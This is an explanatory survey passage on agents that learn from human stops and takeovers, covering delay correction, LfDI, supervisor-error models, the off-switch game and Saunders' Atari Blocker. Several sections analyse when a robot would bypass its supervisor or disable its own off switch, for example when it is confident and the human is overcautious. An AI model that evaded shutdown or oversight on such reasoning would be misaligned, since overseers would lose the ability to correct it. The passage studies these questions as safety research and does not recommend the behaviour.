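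### Late praise and blame

The idea of spreading a late signal over several earlier steps predates the work on inferring danger from stops. Knox and Stone used it in TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"). A person watches the agent and presses one key to approve of its behaviour and another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict this feedback and chooses the action it predicts will get the most approval.

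Knox and Stone's Tetris agent acted less than once a second, so people could judge each move separately. They couldn't do this in Mountain Car, a standard test in which a simulated car rocks back and forth between two hills to build enough momentum to climb out, because the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that the feedback referred to a single earlier action, with every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds equally likely. They gave each recent step a share of the credit or blame equal to the probability that it was the target. If a key press comes at the very end of a step, that step gets no share, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

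Nineteen people trained agents for Mountain Car. On average, these agents earned more reward over 20 attempts than two versions of a standard algorithm that learned without a person. Knox and Stone didn't test an agent without the delay correction, so their result doesn't show how much the correction contributed. Deep TAMER, a later version of TAMER that uses a neural network, also links feedback to a window of recent states and actions, as CREW's *Algorithm Example* explains.

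TAMER's shares depend only on timing and correspond to q(d), the agent's belief about the delay before taking into account where the danger might be. With the delay likelihood, the agent can combine timing with what it knows from other runs. If the supervisor has often let the agent pass through one of the suspect cells, the agent can shift the blame to another.

The two methods also differ in their use of silence. The TAMER agent learns nothing from steps without feedback, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention or left. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) simulated this by delivering appropriate feedback only with a certain probability and by having the trainer leave partway through. An agent that learns from stops can't ignore silence as readily, because most of its record consists of steps without a stop.

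### Marking the last few steps as bad

A cruder remedy, which needs no probabilities, is for the agent to mark every step in a fixed window before an intervention as bad and every earlier step as good. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) introduced this approach as Expert Intervention Learning in *Learning from Interventions* and tested it on a one-tenth-scale model car. At each step, the car scored 64 short manoeuvres and chose the one with the lowest score. Training pushed the scores of bad steps above a threshold and those of good steps below it. The car also learned to copy what the person did during takeovers.

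The method assumes that the person takes over as soon as the car leaves the region they consider good enough. The window was 15 steps long, or about 3 metres. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) explain in *Expert Intervention Learning*, the longer journal version, that they chose this length because the car planned 15 steps ahead, so by the time it entered a bad state, it had usually been planning to go there for 15 steps. They add that 15 steps usually lasted much longer than a person's reaction time, so the window also covered short delays in taking over.

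One driving test compared the window method with HG-DAgger ("human-gated DAgger"), in which the agent copies what the person does after taking over and ignores everything else. At a sharp right turn, the window method needed 311 steps of human control before the car reliably avoided collisions. HG-DAgger needed only 223, but its final driving was considerably jerkier. The window method therefore gained something from the timing of takeovers, which HG-DAgger does not use. The supervisor was told to intervene as consistently as possible, so we can conclude little about supervisors whose delays vary.

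Spencer and colleagues also prove that an agent can learn from good and bad labels alone, such as those from an emergency stop. With enough rounds of training, the agent gets close to the best agreement with the labels that its scoring function allows. This result doesn't solve the problem of late stops, though, because an agent can closely match labels that are wrong.

Long delays make many labels wrong. Suppose a car starts to drift 40 steps before the supervisor takes over. A 15-step window labels the start of the drift "good", so the agent learns to repeat the mistake that caused the takeover. A 50-step window labels the whole drift "bad", but it also gives that label to ten harmless steps before the drift and any sensible braking or steering during it. The same problem occurs in the corridor if the hazard is in cell 2 and the stop arrives in cell 4. A one-step window labels only cell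 4 "bad" and labels cell 2 "good", while a three-step window labels cells 2, 3 and 4 equally "bad".

Zhu and colleagues had this problem when they applied the method to late human takeovers. They tried windows of 5 and 30 steps. Marking all 30 steps as bad worked poorly, which suggested to them that the window contained both good and bad steps. In the final version they used for comparison, they counted only steps outside the 30-step window as good.

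### Asking the supervisor how late they were

Zhu and colleagues' own method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), keeps the long window but leaves open which steps in it were at fault. To make up for this missing information, the supervisor chooses one of four labels after a takeover to describe how far the situation had worsened. The supervisor can also do this after all the driving is over.

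| Label | Situation when the supervisor took over |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent had made a minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown |
| 2 | The agent had made a significant mistake, such as one that would have led to a crash within 10 steps |
| 3 | The run would have ended without immediate action |
| 4 | The agent had already crashed, or the supervisor could no longer prevent the run from ending |

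There are only four labels because people are often inaccurate when they give exact numbers. LfDI treats the label as the supervisor's tolerance in the accumulated-error formula and needs only the order of the labels.

LfDI then compares pairs of driving segments of equal length, which can come from different runs. If the supervisor took over at tolerance 2, the errors in that segment must have added up to more than 2. If another segment passed without a takeover at tolerance 1, its errors added up to at most 1, so the first segment was worse. But if the takeover came at tolerance 1 and the segment without one had a tolerance of 3, either could have been worse, so LfDI does not rank that pair.

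LfDI then trains a neural network to give each state and action a cost, c. If the costs in two segments add up to C₁ and C₂, the probability that the first is worse is

P(segment 1 is worse) = exp(C₁) / [ exp(C₁) + exp(C₂) ]

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to convert scores into the probability of each outcome of a comparison. With totals of 3 and 1, the probability is 0.88. Training adjusts the costs until the model's predictions match as many of the known comparisons as possible. Ordinary lane-keeping occurs in quiet segments as well as before takeovers, so giving it a high cost would make many predictions wrong. A drift that occurs mainly before takeovers can be given a high cost without causing these errors. The network can therefore find the steps in a long window that led to the takeover, without anyone labeling them.

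The comparisons leave one thing undetermined. If every step cost one unit more, all segments would rise by the same amount and every probability would stay as it was. The agent needs to know where zero is, because it later chooses its actions by minimising the square of the cost. LfDI therefore adds a second loss, based on the expert's own driving. It takes an action of the expert, adds random noise ε, and trains the network to give the altered action a cost equal to the size of the noise:

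loss = ( c(s, a* + ε) − ‖ε‖ )²

Here a* is the expert's action in state s. An action that differs from the expert's by 0.2 should then have a cost of 0.2, and the expert's action should have a cost of 0. Finally, the agent trains a policy that keeps the predicted cost low in every state and imitates the expert in the states where the expert drove.

### Crash rates on a simulated highway

The main test used a simulated four-lane highway with more and faster traffic than the standard version. A run ended early if the car hit another vehicle, left the road or drove on the wrong side. Human experts supervised the car and took over more than 2,200 times. Some takeovers were deliberately late because the researchers asked the experts to be more tolerant as the car improved, but many others were late without any such request.

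| Method | Share of runs that ended early | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 0.34 | 928 |
| LfDI without extra unsupervised runs | 0.50 | 833 |
| LfDI with imprecise labels | 0.58 | 706 |
| LfDI without the loss on noisy expert actions | 0.99 | 381 |
| Human comparisons of segment pairs | 0.83 | 513 |
| Loss on noisy expert actions alone | 0.84 | 381 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 510 |
| Window method | 1.00 | 130 |

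When LfDI learns only from supervised runs, its rate of early endings is 0.50, a large improvement on HG-DAgger's 0.85. The rate falls to 0.34 when LfDI also learns from additional runs without a supervisor, in which every crash automatically receives label 4. HG-DAgger can't use such runs because nobody takes over in them, so 0.50 is the fairer figure to compare with 0.85. Outside a simulator, the extra runs would mean letting the car crash.

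The labels matter, since the rate rose from 0.34 to 0.58 when the researchers replaced the expert's own answers with the tolerance they had asked the expert to adopt. That is still better than any of the other methods, so rough information about lateness seems to be useful. The comparison with human judgements of segment pairs also suggests this. That method had a rate of 0.83, even though it used at least as many human answers as there were takeovers, as well as the loss on noisy expert actions. However, LfDI may have had more comparisons to learn from, since it can compare one takeover with many quiet segments.

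The window method's complete failure is harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues blame its assumption that takeovers are prompt, which made its cost estimates too optimistic. Consistent with this, it drove faster than HG-DAgger and LfDI. But when they removed LfDI's loss on noisy expert actions, LfDI drove even faster than the window method and failed almost as often. They describe that loss as part of LfDI and the pair-comparison method but not the window method, so part of the gap may come from the missing loss rather than from delay. The window method also did much worse than HG-DAgger on the highway, which conflicts with Spencer and colleagues' claim that a badly chosen window makes their method no worse than roughly HG-DAgger.

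The differences were smaller in two other driving tests. At a roundabout, 24% of LfDI's runs ended early, compared with 30% for the window method and 36% for HG-DAgger. On a left turn across traffic at an intersection, the figures were 40%, 44% and 45%, and LfDI completed the turn about as often as HG-DAgger. These tests had far fewer takeovers, about 800 and 1,000, so LfDI had less to learn from.

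### The cost of delay itself

The driving tests compare methods but don't show how much a late takeover hurts, so Zhu and colleagues studied this with Humanoid, a simulated human figure that has to keep its balance. Its movements are too complicated for a person to control, so a trained policy served as the expert and took over when the figure's recent actions had differed too much from the policy's. They then trained HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size that differed in average takeover delay.

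| Delay in the training data | Average reward | Early endings |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,165 | 2.14 |
| Average | 3,714 | 4.33 |
| High | 3,343 | 6.69 |

Early endings were about three times as frequent with high delay as with low delay. A late takeover shows the agent how to escape serious trouble but not how to avoid it. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a robot that veers off its path, where the expert takes over just before it hits a tree. The robot learns to avoid the tree but may keep veering off the path.

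LfDI made up for part of the loss. Trained on the high-delay data, it earned an average reward of 3,863, slightly more than HG-DAgger earned with average delay. The pair-comparison method reached 3,739, a difference from LfDI well within the variation between results. The Humanoid test is good evidence that delay does harm, but only modest evidence that LfDI is the best response to it.

HG-DAgger learns from the expert's actions, so we can't use these figures to estimate how badly delay would hurt an agent that receives only stop signals. Simulations by Pronovost and colleagues suggest that delay matters for such an agent too, at least if it learns only to avoid stops.

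### Could the method work with stops alone?

LfDI could make its pairwise comparisons without a takeover, using only the time of each stop and a label for how late it was. But its loss on noisy expert actions requires the expert's own actions, and LfDI failed on the highway without that loss. The designer could collect a few demonstrations separately. Zhu and colleagues included runs that the expert drove from start to finish, but they didn't test whether those runs would be enough without the takeovers.

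An agent that uses the delay likelihood could also ask its supervisor about lateness, but it couldn't use LfDI's labels directly, because they describe how serious the situation had become rather than how much time had passed. In a fast car, a label of 4 may come half a second after a mistake, while a label of 1 may come ten seconds after a drift began. The designer would have to estimate a separate q(d) for each label, using mistakes whose starting time is known.

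## What if the supervisor is mistaken, inattentive or too cautious?

Supervisors make several kinds of mistakes, and each leads the agent to a different wrong conclusion. They may notice a danger but react late, or miss it because they are looking at a phone. When they miss it, the agent's log shows no stop signal, just as if they had watched and approved the step. Supervisors also press the button for no good reason, overestimate danger, and misjudge what the agent is about to do.

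### Steps that nobody watched

Suppose the supervisor watches any given step with probability q and never presses the button while looking away. If P(stop) is the stop model's figure for an attentive supervisor, then

P(quiet step) = 1 − q × P(stop)

In the ten-cell corridor with α = 1 and γₕ = 0.8, the agent assigns equal probability to cell 10 holding a hazard of cost 1 and to the corridor being harmless. It then walks through all ten cells without being stopped.

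| Attention, q | Probability of a quiet step in cell 9 if the hazard exists | Probability of the hazard after the run, if each step has its own chance of a lapse | The same, if a lapse lasts the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 2% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 13% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 41% | 47% |

The last column is probably more realistic, since people who look away usually do so for more than one time step. Ten quiet steps then count as a single observation. With q = 0.5, a quiet run can at most halve the odds of danger, no matter how lethal the suspected hazard is.

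An agent that allows for inattention still learns as much from each stop, because q, the probability that the supervisor is paying attention, scales the probability of a stop by the same factor wherever the danger is, and so cancels out. But the agent needs many more steps without a stop to conclude that a place is safe.

An agent that doesn't account for the supervisor's inattention underestimates serious hazards most. With α = 1, it estimates the expected danger in a cell as −ln(1 − stop rate). If the supervisor watches half the time, the stop rate can't exceed 0.5, so the estimate can't exceed 0.69. Hazards with true dangers of 10 and 1,000 both get an estimate of 0.69, and the agent would cross either to gain 3 points. More data makes the agent more confident in the wrong estimate. Poletti and colleagues treat the lack of a stop as "safe-feedback", so with a distracted supervisor their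 agent would label unwatched runs as safe.

When the danger is mild, the agent can't distinguish an inattentive supervisor from a relaxed one, because the stop rate depends almost entirely on the product of q and α. When the danger is great enough, the agent can tell them apart, because a relaxed supervisor who is watching will nearly always stop it, while an inattentive one still misses a fraction 1 − q of the hazards.

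### Stops with no danger behind them

The expected-danger model assigns zero probability to a stop when there is no danger ahead, so a single accidental press can make the agent certain of a hazard that doesn't exist. Suppose the agent starts with a 10% probability that the hazard in cell 10 exists, and the supervisor presses the stop button by accident while the agent is in cell 1. The agent then assigns the hazard a probability of 100%, and no number of runs without a stop can lower it.

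The remedy is to add a small false-alarm rate ε to every step:

P(stop, with false alarms) = ε + (1 − ε) × P(stop)

With ε = 0.01, the same accident raises the probability of the hazard from 10% to 60%, and one complete run without a stop brings it down to 2%. The allowance also weakens genuine warnings. With ε = 0.1, even a justified stop in cell 1 raises the probability only to 19%.

### Too much caution

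An agent that mistakes a nervous supervisor for an ordinary one overestimates every danger. Even if the agent knows how nervous the supervisor is, each stop still keeps it from seeing the states that would have come next. With the hazard in cell 10 and α = 1, 46% of runs reach cell 5 and 7% reach cell 9. With a more nervous supervisor (α = 5), 2% reach cell 5 and fewer than two in a million reach cell 9.

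An overly cautious supervisor protects the agent best from the hazard but teaches it the least about where the hazard is. The agent gets plenty of stops, but nearly all of them are close to the start, so they give it hardly any evidence about the hazard's location. To tell a hazard in cell 8 from a slightly worse one in cell 9, the agent has to get past cell 8. If the hazard is in cell 8, the chance of getting past it falls from the earlier 1 in 64 to about one in a billion when α = 5.

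Some supervisors are pessimistic, meaning they overestimate the chance that things will go wrong. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) models pessimism by multiplying the probability of each outcome by a factor that grows exponentially with how bad the outcome is. Suppose an agent next to a hazard of cost 1 has a 10% chance of stumbling into it. At a pessimism strength of 2, the supervisor acts as if the chance were 45%, and an agent that assumes the supervisor is accurate infers a cost of about 4.5. If the agent is certain to enter the hazard, pessimism doesn't change the stop rate, whereas extra caution raises it in both cases. An agent could therefore distinguish pessimism from extra caution by comparing how often the supervisor stops it before certain and uncertain dangers.

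### What the supervisor expects the agent to do

People stop an agent because of what they think it will do next. Suppose the corridor has a harmless side room off cell 5, and the agent has learned to turn into it every time. The supervisor thinks the agent may instead walk on to the hazard in cell 10. If the agent interprets the stops using its own policy, it infers the following (α = 1, γₕ = 0.8).

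| Chance the supervisor gives to the agent walking on | Probability of a stop in cell 5 | Cost the agent infers for cell 5 | Share of runs in which the agent gets to turn off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 90% |

The agent wrongly infers that there is a hazard at the junction in cell 5. The supervisor stops the agent more often as it approaches the junction, then no longer stops it once it has turned, because its direction is now clear. A small hazard in cell 5 would produce exactly the same record of stops, so further runs at the same level of trust don't correct the mistake.

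If the agent knew what the supervisor expected, it could trace the stops to cell 10, which is on a path it would never have taken. That would be useful if its policy changed later. But if the supervisor is also wrong about cell 10, the agent learns to treat a harmless cell as dangerous, and because it doesn't plan to go there, it may never discover the mistake.

The last column shows why trust can be slow to build. A supervisor who expects the worst ends two thirds of the runs before the agent can show that it turns off, so they see little evidence to change their mind. If this supervisor is also very cautious, with α = 5, the agent gets to turn off in only 0.4% of runs. As trust grows, the supervisor sees more of the agent's good behaviour, so trust can grow faster. The supervisor then stops the agent less often at the junction, although the junction hasn't changed. An agent that pools all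 its records averages over the periods of lower and higher trust, so it still infers some of the imaginary hazard.

A supervisor may also keep trusting an agent after its behaviour has got worse. Suppose an update makes the agent walk on towards cell 10 again, while the supervisor still puts the chance of this at 0.1. Even if the supervisor realises the mistake as soon as the agent passes the junction, about 8% of runs reach the hazard, compared with 3% under a supervisor who expected this behaviour from the start. In cells 1 to 5, the agent sees so few stops that it estimates the danger at a tenth of its true level.

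These figures are based on the assumption that people stop a trusted agent less often. But in the shape-sorting experiment by Wang and colleagues, needless corrections were more common with the competent robot. A designer therefore can't assume that interventions will become less frequent as an agent improves.

The agent can reduce the mismatch by displaying its intended path, as in the stop model by Ghosal and colleagues. The display helps only if the agent follows that path and the supervisor believes it will.

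### Should a robot let a fallible person switch it off?

So far, the agent has had no say in whether the button works. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give it one in the off-switch game, where a robot that can disable its own switch decides whether to leave it working. The robot wants whatever the human wants but doesn't know exactly what that is. It moves first and has three options:

- Act at once, bypassing the human, which yields the action's unknown value U.
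- Propose the action and wait. The human, who knows U, either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.
- Switch itself off, which yields 0.

Suppose the robot estimates an 80% chance that the action is worth 1 and a 20% chance that it is worth −3. Acting at once yields 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average. A rational human allows the action only when it is good, so waiting for the human's decision yields 0.8 on average.

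Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the other two options, whatever the robot believes, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. A rational human vetoes only harmful actions, so the robot loses nothing by offering the veto and gains whenever it was about to make a mistake. If the robot is certain of U, it gains nothing by waiting, and any chance that the human decides wrongly makes waiting the worse choice.

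If the human can make mistakes, the robot has to weigh its own uncertainty against the human's errors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the Boltzmann choice model, in which the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. At β = 1, the human in the example allows the good action with probability 0.73 and the bad one with probability 0.05. Waiting then yields 0.56, well above the 0.2 from acting at once. But if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, acting at once yields 0.96 and waiting only 0.72, so the robot does better to bypass the human.

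For a normally distributed belief about U, with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the robot's incentive to wait:

incentive = σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × P(the human overrules the robot's best guess)

The slope measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value, U, rises. If the human's choice doesn't depend on U, the slope is zero and only the loss from being overruled remains. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car can judge what it should do and the toddler can't, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

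Designers can't solve the problem just by making robots less certain. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, giving the robot more uncertainty than the evidence justified strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

### Which errors give the robot a reason to bypass its supervisor?

Neither the Boltzmann model nor the normal distribution is essential, though both are convenient. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows any belief about U and any pattern of human error. It models a fallible human as a rational player whose goals sometimes flip, so that the human picks the better option by their true values with some probability and the worse one otherwise. Because there are only two options, this covers every way of being wrong.

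The robot's choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. Their proof implies that acting at once beats waiting exactly when

P(good) × P(human blocks a good action) × average gain > P(bad) × P(human blocks a bad action) × average loss

The corollary as printed has a small error in the left-hand term. The left side is what the robot loses to needless vetoes, and the right side is what it gains from justified ones. With the example's values of 1 for a good action and −3 for a bad one, the choice is as follows.

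| Option | Average value if the robot is 80% sure the action is good | If it is 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Wait for a perfect supervisor | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Wait for one who misses half the bad actions | 0.50 | 0.975 |
| Wait for one who blocks half the good actions | 0.40 | 0.495 |

A supervisor who sometimes fails to press the button is a weaker safeguard, but inattention alone never gives the robot a reason to bypass them, because waiting for them doesn't leave it worse off in this game. If the supervisor is too cautious, the robot does have a reason to bypass them once it is confident enough. This matters for an agent that learns from stops, because each round of learning makes it more confident. If its stop model is wrong, it can become confident in the wrong conclusion. If it could also disable its switch, its incentive to do so would then be strongest when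 it most needed correction. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot without uncertainty will disable its switch when the human is imperfectly rational, and draws a similar lesson for machine-learning models of human preferences.

Even a perfectly rational supervisor may not be enough if the robot has information that the supervisor lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is old or modern, with both possibilities equally likely in each case. Old code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Modern code is worth 5 on version 2.0 and −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the machine.

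If the assistant always asks, the human can't tell which code is waiting and does best to approve only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75, because the human can then infer from each question that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information can even lead the best-performing assistant to ask less often. These results hold even though the assistant has no conflict of interest with the human and neither makes mistakes.

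All these results concern a single decision and assume that asking has no drawbacks. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to a sequence of states, where an AI can learn to ask only when the risk is high. Supervisors also get tired, and an agent that asks too often may make them less attentive, which makes asking less useful.

### Can behaviour reveal both what a person wants and how they err?

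Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an agent can't learn both a supervisor's values and their faults from the same record without further assumptions. They split a person into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

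The proof also applies to stops, without change, because pressing a button in certain situations is a form of behaviour. Suppose a supervisor always stops a robot before a staircase. They may want to protect the robot and be good at it, want it to fall and be hopeless at making that happen, or want nothing and press the button by reflex. Each explanation predicts every press, so watching the supervisor for longer can't rule any of them out.

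Preferring the simplest account would not reliably identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. By this measure, the reflex account is among the simplest, because it needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. The hopeless saboteur is about as simple as the competent protector, because adding two minus signs turns one into the other. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic account of human biases is much more complex than the reflex account, though they support this with examples rather than a proof.

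Stop models avoid the result by assuming part of the answer. The expected-danger model assumes that danger costs are at least zero and that a stop becomes more likely as danger rises, which excludes the saboteur and the reflex. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" because observations alone can't justify them. They are easy to accept for a staircase. It is harder to say how much of a nervous supervisor's behaviour reflects their values and how much is a mistake, and the stops don't provide enough information to separate the two.

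### How wrong can the model of the supervisor be?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which wrong assumptions about how a person chooses actions are harmless when an agent infers a reward from that person's behaviour. If the agent assumes a perfect decision-maker, no departure from that model is safe. If it assumes the Boltzmann model instead, it still finds the best policy as long as the person takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes, even if the probabilities don't follow the Boltzmann formula.

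For a single choice between stopping and continuing, the agent in effect trusts the majority of the supervisor's decisions. Random mistakes do no harm if the supervisor is right more than half the time in each situation. But a supervisor who stops a harmless action six times out of ten will mislead the agent, no matter how many stops it observes.

Skalse and Abate later traced the standard models' extreme sensitivity to the fact that two almost unrelated reward functions can produce nearly the same behaviour. An arbitrarily small error about how actions change the environment can also lead to a very different inferred reward.

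The expected-danger model is more robust to small errors. The cost of a corridor cell is the expected danger there minus γₕ times the expected danger in the next cell, so if each estimate of expected danger is off by at most 0.05, the cost is off by at most 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.09. An error about the supervisor's foresight also has a proportionate effect. For example, assuming that γₕ is 0.79 instead of 0.8 shifts the inferred cost of cell 9 by 0.01. This robustness requires that the agent has enough data from every cell and that costs can differ freely between cells. Even then, a large error about the supervisor, such as when half the steps go unwatched, can still have a large effect on the inferred costs.

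Chan and colleagues used simulations to test how badly an agent infers rewards when its model of a person is wrong. They altered the standard equation for optimal planning to simulate people who were short-sighted, optimistic, averse to losses or biased in other ways, and had an agent infer rewards from their behaviour. When the agent assumed that these people made only random errors, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. It often did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it got the strength wrong.

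### When a known fault helps

When the agent knew exactly how a person was biased, it learned more from some biased people than from rational ones. In small random environments, this was true for at least one strength of every bias except the one based on gains and losses. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever they wanted, so the agent learned almost nothing about their preferences. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which revealed that preference.

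These experiments used demonstrations, but two of the effects carry over to stops. The short-sighted supervisor in the corridor (γₕ = 0.3) revealed the hazard's position much more precisely than the far-sighted one, but also let far more runs reach it. The advice to learn from biased people is therefore better suited to training in a simulator than on a real road.

Noise in the supervisor's decisions can also help the robot learn. In the off-switch game, a perfectly rational human reveals only the sign of an action's utility U. A Boltzmann supervisor with β = 1 blocks an action worth −0.5 in 62% of cases and one worth −3 in 95%, so the robot can tell a scuffed bumper from a serious crash by counting how often each action is blocked. Chan and colleagues prove this more generally for choices between two actions in a single state, where Boltzmann behaviour can reveal everything about the reward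 even when rational behaviour reveals nothing. However, the robot has to know β, and it also has to see the same decision many times, which is difficult when the decision concerns a crash.

### Test cases, more supervisors and joint estimates

The most direct remedy is to test the supervisor on cases with known answers. Ghosal and colleagues did this in grid worlds, where they gave a simulated person four known reward functions and estimated β from five pieces of feedback on each. An agent that used this estimate to learn from stops and other feedback did about as well as one that knew the true β. When the simulated person made many mistakes, it did much better than an agent that assumed β = 1.

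A designer could stage three kinds of test for the supervisor. Obvious, serious hazards measure attention. If the supervisor misses 3 out of 20, q is about 0.85. Stretches known to be harmless measure false alarms, and mild hazards of agreed cost then measure caution. The tests should look like ordinary runs, because people who know they are being tested may watch more closely than usual. Staged tests also supply part of what Armstrong and Mindermann say is missing, because the designer decides in advance what counts as dangerous.

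A second supervisor helps with lapses in attention. If two people each watch half the time, and their lapses are independent, both miss a given step only a quarter of the time. Jeon and colleagues combine several signals, each with its own β, by multiplying their likelihoods. The same formula would work for several people if their errors were independent. But two people who both distrust a new robot will make the same mistakes, and the agent will treat their shared bias as two independent pieces of evidence. Also, once one person presses the button, we can't see whether the other would have pressed it. They could judge recordings separately instead, but without the pressure of live supervision.

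Comparing supervisors shows only how cautious they are relative to each other. If one person's stops imply twice as much expected danger as another's on the same runs, the agent learns that the first is twice as cautious, but not whether the first is too nervous or the second too relaxed.

The agent can also estimate caution, attention and danger together, by giving each a prior and averaging over the combinations that fit the record. Ghosal and colleagues suggest doing this for β when no test with a known reward is practical. This method still can't separate caution from danger, but it keeps the agent from treating a guess about caution as a fact. If the agent thinks that α is equally likely to be 1 or 4, and the product of α and danger is 4, then the danger is either 4 or 1, with an average of 2.5. An agent that maximises expected reward minus danger would still take a shortcut worth 3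 points, even though there is an even chance that the true danger is 4. A more careful agent would treat the spread of the estimate as a reason to ask first.

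## Can an agent learn from stops without a model of the supervisor?

Bayesian inference requires an assumption about why people stop a machine, and a wrong assumption produces wrong danger costs. A designer can avoid this assumption by training a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to predict stops directly. Each time step becomes a training example labelled "stopped" or "not stopped".

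In the earlier corridor with a hazard in cell 10, a classifier would learn that the supervisor stops the agent on 28% of visits to cell 5 and 55% of visits to cell 9. It doesn't need estimates of the supervisor's caution or foresight, because it only has to match how often stops occur. But it also doesn't learn where the hazard is. If the agent started turning back in cell 9, the classifier would still predict stops in cell 5, whereas an agent with correct danger costs could infer that its new route was safe.

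### A classifier that replaces the human

Saunders and colleagues tried this in 2017 on three Atari video games. In each game, they counted one kind of event as catastrophic: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Two of the researchers supervised for 4.5 hours, watching a slowed-down game and blocking catastrophic actions before they took effect.

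Saunders and colleagues then trained a neural network called the Blocker on these decisions. It used the screen image to score each action the agent proposed, and it blocked any action that scored above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold low because they preferred needless blocks to missed catastrophes. The Blocker then replaced the humans for 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents with oversight caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

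The Road Runner result took two attempts. The first Blocker worked well early in training, but after about 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. The agent's behaviour had changed, and it was reaching situations that the Blocker's training examples covered poorly. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames. The retrained Blocker cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001. They probably changed only a small share of the labels in that time, so a few mistakes by a supervisor can make a Blocker much less effective.

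A test before deployment may not reveal such gaps. Suppose a classifier blocks all 120 catastrophes in a test set. Its true miss rate could still be 2.5%, because a classifier with that miss rate would pass the test about one time in twenty. The Pong agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 frames even after training. Over 100 million frames, it would make about 1,000 attempts, and about 25 could get through. The real number could be higher, since this calculation assumes that later attempts resemble the test cases.

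The Blocker also has to stay on after training. Saunders and colleagues compared it with penalizing the agent for each catastrophe without blocking the action. Agents trained with only the penalty never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking one catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. The agents stopped attempting catastrophic actions only when the researchers froze the network and made it always choose its most probable action.

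An advantage of the Blocker is that other agents can use it. The Pong Blocker also blocked every catastrophe when used with agents of different designs, including one that had previously earned rewards for causing catastrophes.

### Why rare catastrophes make labels expensive

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a Blocker with a simple formula:

human time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

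In Pong, a person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophic examples. In total, that required about 16,000 seconds of human time, or a little over four hours.

The supervisors did not have to watch long for each catastrophe because an untrained agent causes them often. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. If the supervisors had started with an agent that careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. Training the classifier therefore takes more human time when the agent is safer.

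A person also has to watch for longer when the dangerous places are hard to reach. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to find all the rooms with ledges it could fall from. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a person would have to watch for two and a half years.

Among other remedies, Saunders and colleagues suggest having the agent seek out catastrophes early, while a human is there to block them, and calling the human only when the agent nears a dangerous or unfamiliar region. The second remedy requires detecting every new kind of danger, which is nearly as hard as the Blocker's task.

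Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, tried to get more from each label. Their agent learned to predict the effects of its actions and used these predictions to plan, while a human labelled its behaviour. In a small grid world where water was the catastrophe, a blocker trained on 1,000 labelled steps from this agent was right 89% of the time, compared with 78% for one trained on an agent that didn't plan.

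The gain was mostly in fewer needless blocks. Prakash and colleagues report that their blocker also caught more dangerous actions on average, but their figures for the four training sizes average 98% for their blocker and 98.5% for the other. The full system still reached the water 22 times during training, compared with 157 times for an ordinary agent with a blocker. Its blocker had caught every dangerous action in the test at that training size, so the test was again a poor guide to later performance.

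### Predicting the next takeover

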